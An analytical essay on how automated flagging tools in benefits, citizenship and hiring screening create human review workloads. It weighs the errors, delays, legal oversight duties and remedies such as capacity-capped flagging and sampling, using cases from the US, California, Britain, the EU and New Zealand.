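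A federal judge blocked the expanded version of SAVE in June 2026, but the Supreme Court allowed its use again in September while the case continued. By then the tool had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). If 21% of the people flagged were citizens, as in Texas, the tool wrongly flagged about 6,000 of them. The groups suing the government said it had not released an error rate.

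Letters that arrive shortly before an election leave voters and officials little time to correct a mistake. North Carolina wrote to nearly 1,400 flagged voters two days before early voting began in October, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). The state confirmed that citizens could still vote while it resolved the queries, but some recipients may have thought they couldn't. In Utah, more than 4,000 people who had not replied to similar letters received ballots for federal races only.

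### A screening error at Immigration and Customs Enforcement

A tool can also create work by wrongly letting people skip a step. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to find job applicants with police experience, who needed only four weeks of online training instead of an eight-week course in person. The tool reportedly put people on the short course because their résumés contained the word "officer", as in "compliance officer", or because they had written that they wanted to become an ICE officer.

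ICE discovered the screening error in autumn 2025, more than a month into a hiring drive, according to Police1's *AI screening error led to ICE hires being deployed while undertrained*. It then began checking résumés manually and recalled the affected recruits for full training, including some already working in field offices. The account comes from anonymous officials who spoke to NBC News and did not know how many recruits were undertrained. They called the tool AI, but the behaviour they describe resembles a simple keyword search.

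A few such mistakes could cancel a large saving in screening time. If a person needs five minutes to check a résumé, a tool that screens 10,000 of them saves about 833 hours. A recruit wrongly placed on the short course spends up to 160 hours on it and then has to take the full one. Six such recruits could waste up to 960 hours, not counting the work of finding and replacing them in the field.

ICE could not rely on complaints to find these errors, because recruits excused from four weeks of training had little reason to object. For the same reason, appeals will not reveal benefit claims that a tool has wrongly cleared.

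### The slow route for unusual cases

Do Nascimento points out that when a tool speeds up simple cases, the people left waiting for a human reviewer may be those with a variable income, a non-standard address or a mixture of documents.

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) automatically compares each applicant's details with federal Social Security records and the state's driver's licence records. Someone who gives a middle initial when their licence has the full name may have to send in more documents. EDD moves about 40% of applications to manual processing, partly because it requires such a close match. In 2020, a team appointed by the governor found that EDD was sending more claims to manual processing than its staff could handle.

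During the pandemic, EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, because it did not receive or process requested information in time. Each of its field offices had about 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers reached staff. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned EDD's decision in 78% of cases. Even at three hours each, those appeals would have taken 600,000 staff hours.

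The 78% cannot be applied to everyone EDD disqualified, because people with good claims were probably more likely to appeal. But if only one in ten of the 3.2 million who did not appeal were eligible, EDD wrongly refused another 320,000 claims. The legislature did not know the scale of the problem because EDD had reported only 705,000 refusals over roughly the same period, leaving out people it had disqualified on procedural grounds.

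### Whether payment stops during the wait

A delay harms claimants much more if the agency withholds their payments in the meantime. DWP, for example, does not pay an advance until a caseworker has checked the request, but ACC keeps paying weekly compensation while staff review a HICO flag.

Stopping payment on every flagged claim prevents some wrong payments but also withholds money from people who are entitled to it. If all the claims are for the same amount and the wrong ones are entirely invalid, the ratio depends only on the hit rate:

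Money withheld from entitled people per dollar of wrong payments stopped = (1 − hit rate) ÷ hit rate

At the 17.8% hit rate in the invented example, the agency would withhold $4.62 from people with sound claims for every dollar of wrong payments it stopped. In California the figure was at least $1.20, even if every claim EDD did not confirm was fraudulent. The figure would be higher where claims are only partly wrong, as they often are when someone misreports their income.

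An agency can pay a delayed benefit later, but it may never recover money it paid to someone using a stolen identity. However, back pay may come too late for a person who has already missed a rent payment. The Legislative Analyst's Office argued that EDD should have given people 30 days to prove their identity before stopping payment.

The choice also affects how much a backlog matters to the agency. If payments continue, the agency has a financial reason to work quickly, because it keeps paying wrong claims until someone reviews them. If payments stop, claimants go without money while they wait. In December 2022, Michigan's unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments on nearly 80% of them, according to a state audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential. The state was losing no money on those claims, but any honest claimants among them were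 receiving nothing.

### The case for flagging

Not checking claims can be very expensive. EDD suspected about $20 billion of unemployment fraud during the pandemic, 94% of it in temporary federal programmes that did not require the basic safeguards of the regular state scheme. Even if EDD counted too many unanswered identity checks as fraud, the true amount was probably large.

Flagging can work well when fraud arrives in a sudden wave. In early May 2022, criminals flooded EDD with an estimated 47,000 suspicious claims when it would normally have received about 7,000 applications, according to the journalist David Lightman. EDD did not pay these claims, which could have cost up to $560 million. It expected the extra checks to make things harder for legitimate claimants and perhaps slow their payments. If nearly all the suspicious claims were fraudulent, that burden seems reasonable, and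 the hit rate would have been far higher than for the claims EDD suspended in 2020.

Investigations can also recover money after it has been paid. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), Michigan's unemployment agency reported charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered. It did not say how many staff hours the work took or how much of it started with an automated flag.

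Some people benefit from being flagged. DWP's Targeted Case Review also corrects underpayments, and ACC says that a HICO flag can lead to extra support. A claimant who has been underpaid for a year might gladly spend three hours on a review. But agencies usually publish one total for all errors, so it is hard to tell how many claimants benefited.

Martin and colleagues add that people also face delays when agencies lack such tools. Before the pandemic, American states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time, but the share fell below 60% when applications surged. Tools that help staff clear simple claims could have reduced those delays. California's EDD already processed many applications automatically but had too few staff to handle those that failed the automatic checks, which suggests that the benefit depends on what happens to the remaining claims.

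## Ways to reduce the review load, and the limits the law sets

An agency with more flagged cases than its staff can review can flag fewer, divide them better among staff, or let software decide some without human review. How far it can take these measures depends partly on the law. Rules in Europe, Britain and the United States set out in some detail what a reviewer must be able to do but give almost no guidance on how long a review should take.

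### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle bars organisations from using automation alone to make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. One exception is for decisions that national law authorises, if that law also protects the person's rights. Guidance from European data protection authorities says that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, so a token check is not enough. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An agency whose caseworkers nearly always follow a score could therefore come under Article 22 even though a person signs each decision.

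The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who receives public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". This could include enough time and colleagues, but the Act doesn't say so.

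These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules the country had inherited from the EU. An organisation may now make most significant decisions solely by automated means, as long as it tells the people affected, lets them contest the result and provides human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", a term ministers can define in regulations.

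Reviewing cases only when someone asks would greatly reduce an agency's workload, but many wrong decisions would probably stand. In Michigan, only about 7% of the fraud findings reached an appeal, and the agency later reversed 70% of the findings it re-examined.

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI or stop using it. The practices include testing before use, monitoring for harm, staff training, fail-safes and a consistent appeal process, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. An agency can waive a practice that would seriously impede a critical operation.

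FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the requirements. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every AI use that fell short. NASA reported that it had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed an independent review as unfinished. The Department of Energy relabelled two tools as not high-impact, which exempted them. Several departments neither replied nor published an updated inventory, including Homeland Security, which runs the SAVE citizenship checks.

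The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all the compliance fields for 90 high-impact AI uses. Three months later, a congresswoman told a hearing that the department had lost 2,700 claims examiners. An agency can complete every field and still have too few reviewers, because the listed practices include training reviewers but not employing enough of them.

None of the four laws and policies sets a minimum time per review or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. Naito (2026) similarly argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that oversight rules in general, including Article 14, specify what reviewers must do but not how review capacity should keep up with a growing volume of work. Laws that mention time tend to set a maximum, such as the 96 hours for an EU travel authorisation.

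A minimum review time per case might be worth setting. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Under the present rules, an agency could assign 100 files a day to a trained official with full authority, unless a court or regulator decided that the reviews had become a formality.

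### Flagging only as many cases as staff can review

The simplest remedy is for the agency to rank the cases and flag only as many from the top as its reviewers can handle, instead of flagging every case above a fixed score. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in their paper on *FiFAR*, a simulated dataset for testing how to divide fraud checks between people and software, stress that capacity has to be set for short periods such as a day.

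In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, suppose the agency has 7,500 review hours, enough for 5,000 reviews of 90 minutes. By reviewing the 5,000 highest-scoring claims, it would find roughly 1,400 of the 3,000 errors, compared with 150 if it chose claims at random. It should flag slightly fewer than 5,000, perhaps 4,500, because delays grow steeply when reviewers have no spare time for busy days.

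The agency misses the other 1,600 or so errors and becomes less consistent, because a claim that staff would review in a quiet week may pass unread in a busy one. Managers may not notice the loss, since an office that caps its flags has no backlog and meets its deadlines. The agency could publish how many cases scored above its usual threshold but went unreviewed.

This works only for tools that select cases for an extra check. An office that has to decide every application can't leave the surplus unread. ACC could do this with HICO, which selects claims already in payment. Instead, ACC widened the pool of claims by lowering the minimum time on compensation from 70 days to 50, although it had also expanded its clinical team.

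### Matching cases to reviewers

Some reviewers are better than others at particular kinds of case, and software may be better than any of them at a few. In an approach researchers call "learning to defer", a system learns from past decisions which reviewer is likely to be right about a case, or whether the software is, and assigns new cases accordingly.

Early versions ignored workload, so they could send every case to the best reviewer. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, added a limit for each person. They train one model to estimate whether a case is fraudulent and another to estimate how likely each reviewer is to judge it correctly. A program then looks for the set of assignments that solves this problem:

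Maximise the sum, over all cases, of P(the chosen decision-maker is right about the case)

Each case must go to exactly one decision-maker, and nobody may receive more cases than their limit. Alves and colleagues also weight the training data so that more serious errors count more when the models are trained.

Suppose two reviewers can take one case each. Anna has a 95% chance of being right about the first case and 90% about the second. Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. Anna is more likely to get the first case right, but giving it to her leaves Ben with the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Swapping the cases raises it to 1.80.

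The researchers tested the method on simulated bank account applications modelled on real ones. Of the simulated applications, 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts and the fraud model each decided about a tenth of the flagged applications. The table shows the average penalty for errors per 100 flagged applications when the tool flagged about 5% of legitimate applicants. The penalty for a missed fraud is 1, and the penalty for wrongly rejecting an honest applicant varies.

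| Wrongful rejections that cost as much as one missed fraud | Model decides alone | Random assignment | Learned assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| About 18 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| About 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 10.2 |

In the middle row, learned assignment cut the cost by 15% compared with random assignment. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% across six scenarios, which included a higher flagging rate. Their method was clearly better than the alternatives in five scenarios. In the sixth (top row), it beat random assignment in only 56% of test runs, which could be due to chance.

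These costs suit a bank better than a benefits office. In the data for the middle row, the simulated analysts wrongly rejected about 28% of the honest applicants they reviewed, because the assumed costs gave little weight to such mistakes. No algorithm can determine how many people an agency should be willing to refuse wrongly to stop one fraud, so the agency would have to decide that first.

The method improved accuracy but did not reduce hours, because each analyst had a fixed share of the cases. It also needs a lot of data. The researchers used about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, and results worsened with fewer. An agent in DWP's Targeted Case Review, who completes about one review a day, would need more than ten years to make that many. The method also requires a record of which past decisions were right, and in benefits work the only record is often the reviewer's own conclusion.

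Where the law requires a person to make every decision, the agency could not assign cases to the fraud model, which would remove part of the benefit. Staff may also object, because the best reviewers would get the hardest cases and could then look worse in performance statistics. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases so that they can be compared fairly. They have not tested the assignment method on real analysts, who may tire of getting one difficult case after another.

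### Letting software approve but not refuse

An agency can avoid many reviews by letting software make only favourable decisions, as ACC does when it accepts simple injury claims automatically but leaves every refusal to staff. In the earlier example of an office with 1,000 claims a week, officials spent half an hour each on 600 simple claims and an hour each on the other 400. If software approved all the simple claims without review, the weekly workload would fall from 700 hours to 400.

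Without human review, nobody catches the wrong approvals. If 2% of the 600 were wrong, the office would pay 12 claims a week that it should have refused or changed. Some of those claimants might later have to repay the money. Software may also approve a claim at too low a rate, and a claimant who doesn't know the rules has no reason to complain.

Article 22 of the GDPR has no express exception for favourable automated decisions, so an EU agency would be safest with a national law that authorises them. Staff should also know that the claims left after automatic approval are not typical. A larger share have real problems, and others are honest but unusual. A reviewer who counts the lack of automatic approval against the claimant will refuse too many claims.

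### Sorting by confidence

Some agencies let software act alone only when its confidence is high. Gipuzkoa's document-sorting system, ERREKA, sorts those documents automatically. Officers approve its suggestion with one click when confidence is moderate and sort the document manually when it is low. Do Nascimento doesn't report how many documents fall into each confidence level or how often officers change the suggested route.

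Suppose that sorting a document by hand takes five minutes, and that of 1,000 documents, 600 fall in the high band, 250 in the middle and 150 in the low. If the system routes the high band automatically, and staff approve each middle-band document with one click in 30 seconds and sort the low band by hand, they need about 15 hours instead of 83. If 3% of the high-band documents go to the wrong office and each takes 20 minutes to redirect, that adds six hours.

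A wrongly routed document usually causes only a delay, so a few mistakes are tolerable. One-click approval is riskier for benefit decisions, especially because it makes agreeing with the AI much quicker than disagreeing. If an agency used it for these decisions, reviewers would have to resist automation bias while deciding each case in 30 seconds.

Confidence can also be misleading when the problem is rare. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested a technique called conformal prediction on 15 datasets, covering problems such as card fraud, loan defaults and hospital readmissions. The software lists every plausible answer for a case. If the list contains exactly one answer, the software acts on it, and otherwise a person decides. The aim was for the list to include the right answer 90% of the time.

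| How the 90% target applied | Rare cases with the right answer on the list | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| To all cases together | 30.5% | 12.5% |
| To rare and common cases separately | 92.2% | 38.3% |
| Separately, with extra caution about costly errors | 97.7% | 71.9% |

With a single target, the software could do well on common cases but miss most of the rare ones. Separate targets solved this, largely by sending more cases to people. The most cautious version left nearly three-quarters of the work to reviewers, so an agency that protects rare cases may save much less time than the headline accuracy figure suggests.

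Singh and colleagues argue that the extra reviews are justified. When a review cost half as much as a false alarm, their cautious method had an average cost of 0.313 per case, compared with 0.510 for software using the best single threshold. But elsewhere they report 0.340 for that threshold, which would make the saving only 8%. The savings also disappear if reviewers are wrong in 18% of cases or more, and an agency can't know whether its reviewers are below that rate unless it measures their mistakes.

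### Limiting what comes in

Naito thinks institutions that accept submissions from anyone will eventually have to limit their intake. His main examples are patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where people can use AI to write more and longer submissions. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

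If the work grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity stays the same, then:

Years until overload = ln(capacity ÷ current work) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth)

If the work grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets 2.6 years of growth. Even permanently cutting the work by 95%, for example with a much stricter threshold, offsets only 11.4 years. Naito concludes that an institution has to slow the growth itself.

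Naito proposes a weekly cap on reviewers' total hours, with unfinished work carried over. The office would also score each submission by features a computer can count, such as pages and references. Short submissions would join the queue directly. If a submission was very long or exceeded a person's allowance, a real person with a verified identity would have to wait before it could join. Naito rejects a fee because rich submitters could pay it.

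The cap protects reviewers from overload, but if more work keeps arriving than it allows, either the backlog grows without limit and applicants wait longer, or the office has to turn away a rising share of the work. In Naito's simulation, the scheme postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. However, Naito chose the inputs himself, and in most runs the advantage disappeared if the scheme's effect on workload wore off within about six years.

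The proposal fits benefits badly. People who are disabled or have several sources of income often have to send more documents, so a score based on length would delay their claims. Naito acknowledges that his design raises ethical concerns about unequal burdens and timely access. The number of people who can claim a benefit is also limited, so claims are less likely than patent applications to grow endlessly. The idea may be more useful against sudden floods of fraudulent claims, like the one California faced in May 2022, because verifying identity before a claim enters the queue would spare reviewers most of the work.

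### Sampling, planted errors and judging first

Where the law allows automated decisions, an agency can have staff check a random sample instead of every case. If it makes 10,000 such decisions, reviewing 500 of them at 90 minutes each takes 750 hours, compared with 15,000 hours for all of them. If 2% of the decisions are wrong, the reviewers would find about ten errors, enough to show roughly how common errors are. But about 190 other people would still have a wrong decision, so the agency can use sampling to monitor the system but not to protect each person. When the error rate rises, the agency also has to pause the tool or reopen similar cases.

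Naito suggests regular audits with planted errors to find out whether reviewers' checking has deteriorated. Naito also suggests comparing daily workload with error rates to find the point at which mistakes start to increase. ACC could use that comparison to test whether 72 hours is long enough. In the example with 11,800 flags, reviewing 100 planted files would take 150 hours, less than 1% of the total, plus the time to prepare them. The files have to look real, and the agency must make sure that nobody acts on them. If managers used the results to punish individuals, staff would have a reason to look for the planted files instead of reading every file carefully.

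An agency can also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the flag or score. That way they can't copy the tool's result, and the agency learns how often they change their minds after seeing it. DWP never shows caseworkers the score for Universal Credit advances.

Requiring reviewers to judge a case before they see the tool's output uses up the time the tool was supposed to save, but an agency can require it for only some cases. If reviews took 30 minutes with the tool's help and 90 without it, requiring independent judgement for a random tenth of the 11,800 flags would raise the total from 5,900 hours to 7,080. The extra 1,180 hours seem worthwhile, because they would help the agency learn whether it can trust the other nine-tenths.

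### Protecting people while they wait

Do Nascimento proposes a "safe-hold rule" under which nobody loses a benefit, misses a legal deadline or counts as non-compliant while a case awaits human review. He would allow exceptions for urgent threats to public safety. The rule doesn't shorten the queue, but it makes the agency bear the consequences of its own uncertainty. An agency might reasonably also keep a narrow exception for strong evidence of identity theft.

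He also wants agencies to measure what happens in the queue and show it to managers on a dashboard, including:

- the share of cases sent to a person, by type of case, language and region
- the number of open cases per qualified reviewer
- how often reviewers reverse the software's suggestion
- how many people give up, or come back with the same problem

Before launch, an agency would run a 30-day trial on old or parallel cases to estimate these numbers. It would then set a limit on how long a case can stay open and decide in advance when to add staff, change the threshold or pause the tool.

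This is cheap compared with the other remedies, and it would have exposed the unopened mail in California much sooner. But if managers judge a team by the time to the first human action, staff can game the number by opening a file, writing a note and putting it back. The reversal rate is as hard to interpret as any override rate, so managers would also need results from random samples or planted errors.

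### The case for dropping the reviewer

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing cuts. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wants AI tools to do the work and then report back.

Rojas was talking about IT tools, not food assistance, which his department also oversees. He would let software run without a person only if it had minimal access rights, continuous monitoring and a good system for managing risk. These limits can contain a mistake in a computer network, but a family that wrongly loses its benefits is harmed at once, however few access rights the software had.

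His argument about resources is stronger. If an agency can't review its flags properly, a rule requiring review may only lead staff to sign off on cases without examining them. But a shortage of reviewers is also a reason to flag fewer cases, and Rojas's plan still needs people to read what the tools report. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, and said that whoever does so remains responsible for the consequences.

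New Zealand has gone further for welfare. Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill under urgency on 29 May 2026, so it skipped the committee stage where the public can comment, as Crimp reported in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*. Since 1 July, the Ministry of Social Development has been able to automate more of its decisions, according to Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* (2026).

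The government argues that automation would free up staff time. Louise Upston, the minister responsible, said in New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward, and that automating those would free case managers to help people find work. She said the system would handle only decisions that need no discretion, and that it does not use generative AI. Officials told MPs in June that using automated tools for some benefit decisions was a "no-brainer", according to Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026).

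*Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), a statement by the Ministry of Social Development, describes the ministry's plan to ask people on certain benefits to confirm their details at least once a year. If people confirm them, the system continues the payment at the same rate. If they report a change, an employee reviews it. If they don't reply in time, the system suspends the benefit. Staff must also look at some cases before payment continues, for example when someone has declared no change in income, housing costs or disability costs for three years.

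The statement says that automation will reduce the burden on frontline staff, but it doesn't estimate how many hours of staff time will be saved, which is supposed to justify the automation. The ministry expects changes to payment rules in the bill and a related law to save NZ$158 million over five years. The bill contributes about NZ$20.5 million of that, all from a change to what happens when a beneficiary's child turns 18.

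Critics object to how much the law allows. Ricardo Menéndez March, a Green MP, said a computer cannot weigh what a family needs or what happens to people who are refused. In the Green Party's *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people’s survival* (2026), he compared the law to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients after averaging their yearly income. The comparison is too strong for the uses the ministry has described, since confirming an unchanged payment is much safer than calculating a debt. But the law lets the ministry approve automation for "any decision" under the provisions it covers, which is much broader than what the minister described. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the added safeguards but remained concerned about this general power.

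The Public Service Association, the country's largest union, objects to replacing staff with automation. In *Maxim Institute report should be wake up call for Govt*, it says the government has cut 8,700 public service jobs and has no evidence that AI can fill the gap. It welcomes AI that makes its members more productive. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, but the conservative think tank it cites also recommends that AI support rather than replace human judgement in decisions that affect people's rights.

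In August, the Public Service Association, a union, pointed to people whose benefits the ministry had wrongly suspended after an earlier law change swamped it with paperwork. The union's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) argues that automation with less human oversight could cause larger mistakes. The government could draw the opposite conclusion, because people had processed that change by hand and software doesn't fall behind with simple confirmations. The example is more worrying for automatic suspensions, because the system could treat someone whose reply is sitting unread in a backlog as if they had never answered.

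The ministry gives people at least 20 working days' notice where practicable, which should prevent some of these mistakes. It could prevent more by automating only the favourable decisions. Suppose 90,000 people due for a review confirm that nothing has changed and 5,000 don't reply. If each confirmation used to take an employee ten minutes, automating them would save 15,000 hours. If staff then spent ten minutes on each person who didn't reply, looking for a lost reply or phoning them before suspending their benefit, they would use about 833 of those hours.
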